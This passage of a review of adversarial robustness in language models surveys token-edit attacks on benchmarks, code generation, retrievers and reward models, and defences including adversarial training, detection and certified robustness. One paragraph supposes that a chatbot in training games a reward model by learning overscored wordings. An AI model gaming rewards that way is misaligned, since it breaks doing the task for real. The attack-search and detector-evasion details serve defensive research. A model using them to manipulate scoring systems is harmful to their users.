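In Brittlebench, this share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. But a model that guessed on three questions would produce the same 33% even if the versions were identical. With only one run of each version, the calculation can't separate guesses from sensitivity to wording, so Romanou and colleagues treat the share as an upper bound.

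Guessing might explain the high share for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that models are now similarly competent on GPQA and differ mainly in how sensitive they are to wording. Both explanations are plausible, and rerunning the unedited questions would help to decide between them. It would also show how much chance contributed to the finding that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

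### Models released in 2026

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025. There is very little evidence on token edits for models released in 2026. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, but the losses reported earlier came from random misspellings. Neither that experiment nor Brittlebench searched for the synonyms, insertions or deletions that would cause the largest losses.

TextFooler's high success rates against BERT can't fill this gap, because the models are so different and many of those edits changed the meaning.

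### Random and gradient-guided replacement

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random replacements of subword tokens with replacements found by search, in the same positions. They used 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and six small models: four sizes of GPT-2, from 2019, and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

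They randomly selected up to 5% or 30% of the positions in each passage. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements, as in HotFlip, then tried them all and kept the one that raised the model's loss most. If none raised it, they kept the original token. The control replaced the same tokens with random ones. Because the positions were chosen at random, an attack that also optimized them would probably do more damage.

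The table gives two measures for three of the models. Loss is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Divergence measures how much the text that the model generates after the edited passage differs from what it generates after the original, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Model | Positions picked | Loss, searched | Loss, random | Divergence, searched | Divergence, random |
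|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5% | 5.38 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | 30% | 11.03 | 8.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 XL | 5% | 4.89 | 4.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 XL | 30% | 10.34 | 8.29 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 4.48 | 3.92 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30% | 9.80 | 8.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Searched replacements damaged all six models more than random replacements did. GPT-2's loss on the unedited passages was 3.92. With 5% of positions replaced, the search raised that loss about 1.6 times as much as random replacement did. The divergence in GPT-2's output was exactly zero without edits, so chance can't explain it.

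The comparison doesn't show how much the gradient contributed, because the search could try 50 replacements at each position and the control only one. When Chan and colleagues reduced the shortlist to a single candidate, GPT-2's loss at 30% was 8.91, not much higher than the 8.52 for random replacement. Most of the advantage therefore came from trying many candidates. A control that kept the worst of 50 random tokens would have shown whether the gradient was a better guide than chance.

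The loss may also overstate the damage, because it appears to cover the edited text, including the new tokens, and a bizarre token raises the loss just by being hard to predict. Divergence avoids this problem, and the search had a smaller advantage on that measure.

These edits also don't meet the first section's definition of adversarial examples, because a replacement could be any token in the vocabulary, even one that changed the meaning. The experiment is better evidence about searching than about robustness to synonyms.

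Chan and colleagues tested random WordNet synonyms on GPT-2. With 5% of the words replaced, the loss was 4.21 and the divergence 0.13, compared with 4.67 and 0.21 for random words. Synonyms were less harmful, but WordNet often supplies synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, so some of the remaining effect may reflect real changes in meaning.

### Grading students' answers

In their grading study, Deng and colleagues edited the data in the prompt. The prompt contained a science question, a reference answer and a student's answer, and they applied seven kinds of random edit to the student's answer. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the grades' reliability most. Typos, scanning errors and inserting supposedly unimportant words also reduced it, while paraphrasing made almost no difference.

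This is weaker evidence that a large model is sensitive to synonyms than it seems, because the edits did not always keep the meaning. One question asked what would happen if someone closed a switch in a circuit, and the reference answer was "The motor will run." The model marked a student's answer, "The motor will go on", as correct and the edited version, "The alarm will go off", as incorrect. Deng and colleagues also consider the edited answer incorrect, since the edit had changed the meaning.

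In the other example, a student explained that topaz was the hardest mineral because none of the tools could scratch it. After the edit, the answer said that it was "harder than like even the major minerals" and that "all the fine particles can gotten scratched". The model rejected this answer, as a strict teacher might well do, but its explanation was that the student had named quartz, a word that appears nowhere in the edited answer.

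Deng and colleagues describe only these two cases, so it isn't clear how many of the changed grades were correct. They suggest that changed meaning and broken grammar may explain the general result. That would fit the contrast with paraphrasing and the small effect of GPT-4o's vocabulary changes on most models in Brittlebench, since in both experiments the edits that probably kept the meaning better did less harm.

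The synonym test also doesn't show whether a student could cheat. A student would want a wrong answer to get a higher grade, while these edits mostly made the model reject right answers. To test for cheating, Deng and colleagues replaced whole answers with fixed strings, such as the single word "solution". The model rejected more than 90% of them. A student might do better by searching for small edits to a nearly correct answer, but Deng and colleagues didn't test this.

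### Writing code

It is hard to decide whether two task descriptions require the same program, even when researchers can test the program by running it. Liu and colleagues say that "Generate SQL query for selecting records" and "Craft a database query to fetch entries" have ostensibly the same intent. But the second request doesn't mention SQL, so a query in another database language would be a reasonable answer.

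Researchers edited task descriptions, code and comments in the HumanEval and MBPP programming problem sets to test models including CodeLlama and Llama 3. Word-level edits caused significant problems, while the models were most robust to sentence-level edits. In some tests, the general model Llama 3 was more robust than the specialised CodeLlama. These models are now old, and the word-level result alone doesn't show how often the edited descriptions still specified the same program.

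Brittlebench shows how an edit can break a model's code without making the model misunderstand the task. On HumanEval, word-level edits to the task descriptions lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models copied the edits into their code. After an edit that split words, for example, a model wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The logic is right, but the extra spaces make the code invalid. These scores are therefore weak evidence about how well the models understood the edited descriptions.

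Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, ask how far a task description can move from the original before the generated program fails. If ‖x, t‖ is the distance between an edited description x and the original t, the minimal distance to failure is

Δ(t) = min { ‖x, t‖ : the model fails on x }.

The maximal safe distance, ∇(t), is the distance to the farthest version that the model handles correctly along with every closer version. If there are four versions at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and the model fails only on the one at 0.4, then Δ = 0.4 and ∇ = 0.2. With images, one could close this gap by testing more points between 0.2 and 0.4, but with text there may be no versions in between, so Paul and colleagues report the average of each number over many tasks.

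Their method generates many versions of a description, tests those closest to the original first and stops at the first failure. It therefore searches for the smallest harmful edit, but only among the versions it generated. They applied it to Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B. The models were less robust on more complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading and data structures.

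The published procedure runs the model only once on each version, so chance errors can make the measured distance too short. If a model writes a wrong program 2% of the time regardless of wording, chance alone will stop the search after an average of 50 versions. Models probably make more such errors on complex tasks, so at least some of the difference between simple and complex tasks could come from sampling.

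### Search engines and reward models

Some language models return a score for a text instead of writing a reply. A retriever turns a search query and a passage into vectors and scores the passage by the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A reranker reads the query and the passage together, which takes longer, so search engines use it only on the best results from a retriever. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

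Failures are easier to define for models that score text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited irrelevant passages until they ranked first for a query. They also edited rejected answers until these outscored the answers people preferred. The models were a retriever based on BERT, a reranker based on Qwen3-0.6B and a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B.

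The attack searched for worst-case edits by keeping the 16 best versions of a text and trying up to 256 new ones at each step, for up to 512 steps. One version of the attack used gradients to choose replacements, as HotFlip does, and another took them from a masked language model. A third made simple changes to characters and words, such as deleting or duplicating a word or swapping two letters. The table shows the success rate and the average number of steps, which counts failed attacks as 512 steps.

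| Target | Gradient-guided replacement | Masked-language-model replacement | Simple changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100%, 16 steps | 100%, 34 steps | 99.7%, 63 steps |
| Reranker | 97.9%, 62 steps | 93.8%, 88 steps | 94.2%, 122 steps |
| Reward model | 95.3%, 94 steps | 99.3%, 49 steps | 93.3%, 98 steps |

An attacker can find such edits without access to a model's internals. Against the reward model, replacements from a masked language model worked more often than gradient-guided ones and took about half as many steps. But the search still takes many queries. The gradient-guided attack on the retriever took 16 steps on average, which means scoring about 4,000 texts. Tamber and colleagues warn that smaller budgets can make models look more robust than they are.

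The attack counts as successful if the ranking changes, even if the edited text no longer means the same thing. In a short passage, 34 replacements could change most of the words. Suppose the query is "Who wrote Hamlet?" and an irrelevant passage says that Picasso painted Guernica. Two replacements would make it say that Picasso wrote Hamlet. The passage is now false, but it addresses the query, so it is reasonable for a retriever to rank it highly. Similarly, changing one number could correct a mistake in a rejected answer. The high success rates show that searching for edits can manipulate the scores, but not how often it could do so while keeping the meaning.

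Tamber and colleagues inserted random, unrelated sentences into relevant passages and preferred answers, without searching for ones that would raise the score. These insertions should not have raised the score, but they did 31.2% of the time with the retriever, 21.1% with the reranker and 2.3% with the reward model. The reward model seems fairly robust to random insertions, but a search could almost always find edits that made it prefer a rejected answer. The two tests used different edits and definitions of success, so searching explains only part of the gap.

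The worst case matters for a reward model even when nobody is attacking it. During training, the chatbot produces many answers and becomes more likely to give those that score well. If the reward model scores some wordings too highly, training can find them much as an attack would, and the chatbot may learn to use them in place of better answers.

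## Defences and what they guarantee

Some defences are supported by tests, where a good result means that particular attacks, run in a particular way, rarely fooled the model. Others come with a proof that no edit in a stated set can change the model's answer to a given text, however the attacker searches.

A defence's test results depend on how far the attacker could adapt to it. The easiest test reuses texts that fooled the undefended model. A harder test runs the attack again on the defended model, where it can find the model's remaining weaknesses. The hardest test uses an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

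### Training on edited examples

The most common defence adds edited texts to the training data with their original labels. In the simplest version, data augmentation, the edits are random. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added four randomly edited versions of each IMDB review, then ran a genetic attack on the retrained convolutional network. Its accuracy under attack was 35.2%, compared with 7.9% after ordinary training. Adding up to 64 versions of each review still didn't make the model highly robust. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, so training could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

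Adversarial training runs an attack during training and teaches the model to answer correctly on the edits that currently fool it. This is slow because every step needs a search, and Jia and colleagues considered it too slow to try. Wang and colleagues designed their fast gradient attack partly to make adversarial training practical. Attacking a finished model once and retraining it on the results isn't a good substitute, since the retrained model may have new weaknesses. Morris and colleagues found that one such round didn't make BERT significantly harder to attack.

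In 2026, Tamber and colleagues applied adversarial training to the search and reward models described in the previous section. They penalised a model whenever an edited text scored higher than the original. The edits included gradient-guided replacements, simple changes to characters and words, and insertions of unrelated sentences. They also trained on small shifts of the word vectors. The table compares models trained on all of these with ordinarily trained models. The attacks ran their full search against each trained model, with steps counted as before.

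| Model | Attack | Success rate, ordinary → adversarial training | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Gradient-guided | 100% → 100% | 16 → 24 |
| Retriever | Masked language model | 100% → 100% | 34 → 44 |
| Reranker | Gradient-guided | 97.9% → 94.5% | 62 → 151 |
| Reranker | Masked language model | 93.8% → 92.4% | 88 → 116 |
| Reward model | Gradient-guided | 95.3% → 64.7% | 94 → 272 |
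| Reward model | Masked language model | 99.3% → 97.0% | 49 → 83 |

Training made the attacks slower but rarely stopped them. This might deter an attacker who can make only a few queries, but not one who can make many. Training worked much better against unoptimised inserted sentences. For the reranker, the share of these insertions that raised a text's score fell from 21.1% to 0.3%.

Training on one kind of edit often gave little protection against another. When the reward model was trained only on gradient-guided replacements, the success rate of gradient-guided attacks fell to 68.3%, but that of attacks using a masked language model was still 97.0%. Training the reranker only on inserted text made it slightly easier to attack with replacements.

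The combined training barely affected ordinary performance. The retriever and reranker improved slightly, and the reward model's average score fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. The more robust reward model was also more useful for training a chatbot. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with it and another with the ordinary reward model. In one comparison, a language model used as a judge rated the first chatbot's answers better 46.1% of the time and the second's better 39.9% of the time, with the rest tied.

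### Giving synonyms the same code

Before text reaches the model, the synonym encoding method (SEM) replaces each word with a code shared by its synonyms. If "wonderful", "marvellous" and "terrific" share a code, replacing one with another leaves the model's input unchanged, so the output can't change either. An attacker has to find a replacement with a different code.

Deciding which words belong together is the hard part, because a chain of near-synonyms can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues calculated that if every chain became a single group, one group would contain 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that used this grouping would be very robust but nearly useless. Splitting the chains into smaller groups avoids this problem but gives some synonyms different codes, which an attacker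 can exploit.

In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) compared SEM with adversarial training based on Wang and colleagues' fast attack, using recurrent networks that classified IMDB reviews by sentiment and Yahoo questions by topic. They attacked the networks with PWWS, a genetic search and a particle-swarm search. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

| Defence | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, worst attack | Yahoo, no attack | Yahoo, worst attack |
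|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 60.3% |
| SEM | 86.8% | 61.9% | 72.3% | 55.4% |

SEM lost less accuracy than adversarial training on unedited reviews but was easier to attack. The three attacks take their synonyms from different sources, so they can often find a word outside the original word's group. None of them was designed to exploit SEM's groups. An attacker who knew the groups could save many queries by skipping every replacement that keeps the same code.

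### Detecting edited texts

A detector leaves the target model alone and tries to identify edited texts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model whose training consisted largely of spotting tokens that another model had replaced. They use it without any further training:

1. ELECTRA estimates how likely it is that each token is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens.
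3. It queries the target model with the original and masked texts, and measures how much the model's confidence in its first answer changes.
4. It flags the text if the square of this change exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. This changed BERT's label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion", part of "leiter" and one original word, which changed BERT's label back to science and technology, with 96% confidence. BERT's confidence in world news therefore fell from 54% to at most 4%, a drop of at least 0.50. The square of that drop is at least 0.25, which is high enough for RTD-Guard to flag the text.

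Masking five words usually changes the model's confidence much less in an unedited text than in an edited one. The words that ELECTRA flags in unedited text tend to be names and rare terms, which often matter little to the model's answer. Detectors that mask the words with the largest gradients are more likely to mask a word like "wonderful" and raise a false alarm.

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard against four attacks on three collections of texts. With the threshold set so that it falsely flagged 10% of unedited texts, it caught between 96.3% and 100% of the edited ones. If attacks are rare, most of its alarms would still be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are attacks and RTD-Guard catches 98 of them. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 unedited texts, so only about 9% of the texts it flagged would be attacks.

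The detector needs little computation compared with its rivals, some of which query the model once for every word. It took 35.3 seconds to check 2,444 news articles, about four times the 8.9 seconds BERT alone took to classify them, though Zhu and colleagues call it only marginally slower.

More importantly, the attacks only had to fool BERT, not get past RTD-Guard as well. ELECTRA is publicly available, so an attacker could use it to reject any replacement that looks suspicious. They could also keep searching until BERT's answer stays wrong even after the masking. These requirements would probably lower the attack's success rate, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. It does show that more careful edits alone aren't enough to evade RTD-Guard, which also caught at least 96.3% of the examples from the stricter version of TextFooler.

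### What a certificate claims

A certificate of robustness is a proof about one text x and a set S(x) of edited versions:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The proof holds for every search method, including those not yet invented. The model's answer F(x) can still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of texts for which the answer is both correct and certified.

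A text without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the method may simply have failed to find a proof. An attack has the opposite limitation, since it may miss an edit that works. The model's true accuracy on the worst permitted edits therefore lies between the two measurements:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

This holds only if the attack stays within S(x).

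### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues obtained certificates with interval bound propagation. For each word, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the vectors of all permitted replacements. These values define a box that contains every permitted vector. The method then calculates the lowest and highest output that any points in the boxes could produce.

Suppose a linear classifier labels the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful". Each word has a vector, invented for this example, and the word's score is twice the first coordinate minus the second. The classifier labels the review positive if the sum of the word scores plus 0.3 is above zero. An attacker can replace only "thin" and "wonderful", and the other words contribute nothing to the sum.

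| Word | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| terrific | (0.9, 0.4) | 1.4 |
| marvellous | (0.7, 0.1) | 1.3 |
| thin | (−0.3, 0.4) | −1.0 |
| slight | (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.7 |
| flimsy | (−0.4, 0.2) | −1.0 |

The original review scores 1.8 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.1. The box for "wonderful" runs from 0.7 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. Its lowest possible contribution is 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0. The box for "thin" runs from −0.4 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.4, so its lowest contribution is 2 × (−0.4) − 0.4 = −1.2. No permitted version can score below

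1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.1.

This is above zero, so all nine versions of the review are certified as positive.

The worst real version, with "marvellous" and either "thin" or "flimsy", scores 0.6, but the bound is only 0.1 because the box has a corner at (0.7, 0.4), which is not the vector of any word. If the classifier's constant were 0 instead of 0.3, the classifier would still be robust, with a worst real score of 0.3, but the method couldn't prove it because the bound would be −0.2.

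In a neural network, the method passes the intervals through one layer after another, and the extra slack can build up. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the bounds tight. They minimised

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ is a weight that they increased during training. They also let the network transform the word vectors before it computed the boxes, so that the boxes would fit more closely. Without this step, none of their convolutional networks reached a certified accuracy above 52.2%.

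| Training of a convolutional network on IMDB | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Data augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy must be between 74.2% and 75.0% for the last network, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the network with data augmentation. A stronger attack might reduce the 35.2% figure.

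The method lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. The method doesn't work well for deep models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use on BERT.

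### Bounding the slope and curvature

Bouri and colleagues instead limit how quickly a model's output can change. If an edit shifts input coordinate j by δⱼ, Mⱼ is the steepest possible slope in that coordinate, and Tⱼₖ is the largest possible curvature in coordinates j and k, they prove that

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where F is one of the model's numerical outputs. Their training method, S-GBT, penalises large values of M and T. Earlier work by the same group penalised only M.

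The inequality is true, but its second term can only weaken the guarantee. If the slope never exceeds 0.5, a shift of 1 can change the output by at most 0.5. With a curvature limit of 0.4, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, a weaker bound. Penalising curvature may still make the model more robust, but only experiments can show that.

The experiments measure accuracy under PWWS, genetic and particle-swarm attacks, not certified accuracy as the paper calls it, so they belong with the test results. The headline figure is 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo questions, 23.4 points more than the earlier method. But this is a share of the questions that the network classified correctly before the attack, which were only 63.3% of the total, so its accuracy under attack is about 57% of all questions.

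The comparison with other defences may also be unfair. The paper gives 76.0% for interval bounds under the genetic attack on IMDB, very close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues reported as a share of all reviews. If the figures for the other defences are also shares of all texts, they aren't comparable with those for S-GBT. S-GBT's 83.0% in the same test is about 66% as a share of all reviews, which is worse than interval bounds.

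### Voting over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses a form of randomised smoothing that requires no calculations inside the model. It creates many random versions of a text by replacing each word with one drawn from a set of related words. The model classifies every version, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. The certificate applies to this vote, not to a single run of the model.

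The vote is stable because a word and its synonym have many related words in common. Suppose each has 100 related words, and they share 90 of them. Then 90% of the random draws can be the same whether or not the attacker replaces the word. The model gives the same answer to the same text, so at most 10% of the votes can change.

For a whole text, let oᵢ be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its permitted synonyms. If an attacker can replace every word, the share of votes that can change is at most

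v = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ.

In the worst case, all v of these votes move from the winning answer to the runner-up, so the certificate holds only if the winner leads by more than 2v votes.

Suppose the overlap is 90% for "wonderful" and 95% for "thin", and the other words have no synonyms. Then v = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145. If the original vote is 80% positive and 20% negative, the worst possible result after an attack is 65.5% to 34.5%, so the defence certifies the review as positive. If the original vote is 60% to 40%, the worst possible result is 45.5% to 54.5%, so the defence can't certify the review.

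Longer texts need much larger overlaps. With 20 replaceable words and an overlap of 95% for each, v is 64%, and not even a unanimous vote would be enough. Ye and colleagues get large overlaps by following the chains of synonyms that made grouping difficult for SEM. If a chain connects at most 100 words, they all get the same set, so the overlap is complete. In a larger group, each word's set consists of the 100 words in the group that are nearest to it.

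Choosing the size of these sets involves a trade-off. With a convolutional network on IMDB, certified accuracy was 65.6% with sets of up to 20 words, 81.2% with up to 100 and 65.1% with up to 1,000. Accuracy on unedited reviews was about 88% for the first two sizes but fell to 67.5% for the largest, presumably because the random replacements destroyed too much of the meaning.

Voting needs only the model's outputs, so it also works with BERT, for which Ye and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. TextFooler had lowered an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that their system's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, but this follows only if the attack uses their synonym lists. They also estimate the vote from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

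Results were weaker on Amazon reviews, where the certified accuracy with a convolutional network was 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds. In the causal-intervention paper's tests, SAFER's accuracy on unedited texts fell from 96% to 82%. That paper's method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews, about seven points more than the next best method it tested, although SAFER's originally reported figure was 87.35%. Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because a stricter or looser S(x) can change them a lot.

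### Insertions, deletions and reordering

A certificate for replacements no longer applies if the attacker inserts even one word. Text-CRS, by Zhang and colleagues, also covers insertion, deletion and reordering. It uses a different kind of random noise for each operation:

- For replacement, it favours words that are close in meaning to the original.
- For reordering, it shuffles the positions of words.
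- For insertion, it adds normally distributed noise to the word vectors.
- For deletion, it randomly sets some word vectors to zero.

With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, a standard result for randomised smoothing says that the answer can't change if the input vectors move by less than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two answers and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the vote is 90% to 10%, R is 1.28σ. This is a distance between vectors, so it protects against an edit only if the edit moves the vectors by less than that amount.

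Zhang and colleagues report that Text-CRS reaches an average certified accuracy of 81.7% with recurrent networks and BERT. But Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) argue in *CERT-ED* that Text-CRS can't certify even one arbitrary edit in a text of more than two words. These claims can both be true, because Text-CRS certifies limited edits of particular kinds, while Huang and colleagues want a guarantee against all replacements, insertions and deletions up to a given number.

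Their own method, CERT-ED, provides that guarantee. It builds on *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced random deletion as a way of certifying classifiers and applied it to malware. CERT-ED deletes each word of a text with a fixed probability p, often as high as 90%, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times to get a vote. An edited word can affect a run only if it is not deleted. If the attacker makes r edits, the random deletions remove all traces of them in a share pʳ of the runs. So at most v = 1 − pʳ of the votes can change, and the winner again needs a lead of 2v.

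With a deletion rate of p = 0.9 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the lead is 90 points. Five edits could change up to 41% of the votes, which requires a lead of 82 points, so the answer is certified against five edits. Six could change up to 47%, which requires 94 points, so the answer isn't certified against six. At this rate, even a unanimous vote can't certify an answer against more than six edits. A higher rate allows more edits but leaves less of the text in the model's input.

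The table shows the results for RoBERTa. The last column is the median number of edits for which the answer is certified.

| Texts | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam filtering | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
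| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The method barely harms spam filtering, probably because an unwanted advertisement contains many clues and a few are enough to identify it. It harms sentiment classification most. Huang and colleagues point out that sentiment can depend on a single word, such as "not", which the method usually deletes.

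For sentiment, a guarantee that covers every edit can be a fault, because some edits reverse the meaning. If the positive label for "The acting is wonderful" is certified against any single edit, the classifier must also label "The acting is not wonderful" as positive, which proves that it is undersensitive. The guarantee makes more sense for a long review, where two edits rarely change the overall verdict.

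Huang and colleagues also attacked the defended models directly. On news topics, the defence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 22.1% to 56.1%, and under CLARE from 29.5% to 67.9%. These attacks sometimes succeed because they can make more edits than the certificate covers. An attack that ran for ten minutes counted as a failure, which makes some of the figures less meaningful. On satirical news, every CLARE attack on the defended model timed out.

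The attacks took so long because each prediction is a vote over many runs. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 runs to predict a label and 4,000 to estimate how many edits they could certify, but only 100 per prediction during the attacks. Even 100 might be too expensive for a company that classifies millions of messages a day.

### When the list of synonyms is wrong

Most of these certificates cover substitutions from a list of synonyms that the defender chose. If the list is poor, the theorem still holds for those substitutions, but they don't match the edits that keep the meaning.

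The defender's list of substitutes may leave out words that an attacker could use. In the interval example, the certificate covers "terrific" and "marvellous" as replacements for "wonderful". If "wondrous" contributes only 0.1 to the score, using it gives 0.1 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −0.6, and the classifier labels the review negative. The proof is still correct, because "wondrous" wasn't on the list. Bouri and colleagues note that many certified defences unrealistically assume that the attacker uses the same list as the defender.

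The list may also contain false synonyms. If it includes "laughable" as a synonym for "funny", a sentiment classifier can be certified only if it treats the two words alike. A classifier that correctly treats "laughable" as an insult may fail certification, and training for certification would make it ignore the difference.

Both problems are likely in practice. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word, chosen from its neighbours in counter-fitted word vectors, and Ye and colleagues allowed words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in a similar space. Such lists often include words that match the wrong sense of the original. Jia and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that human readers usually kept the original label after such replacements, which supports a certificate about labels more than one about meaning.

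### Certifying larger models

Jia and colleagues applied interval bounds to small networks. Voting methods extended certification to BERT in 2020 and RoBERTa in 2024. *CluCERT* (2025) applies voting to a large language model, with word replacements in film reviews, news articles and GSM8K mathematics problems. It takes its candidate replacements from WordNet, nearby word vectors and specialised word lists, so they may include many words in the wrong sense.

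CluCERT's experiments used 2,000 texts from each dataset and 1,000 randomly edited versions of each text, which makes two million edited texts per dataset. Running a large language model on that many texts takes much more computation than running BERT. Voting also requires answers that a program can count, such as a label or the final number in a mathematics problem, so certifying open-ended replies would first require a reliable way to decide which ones agree.
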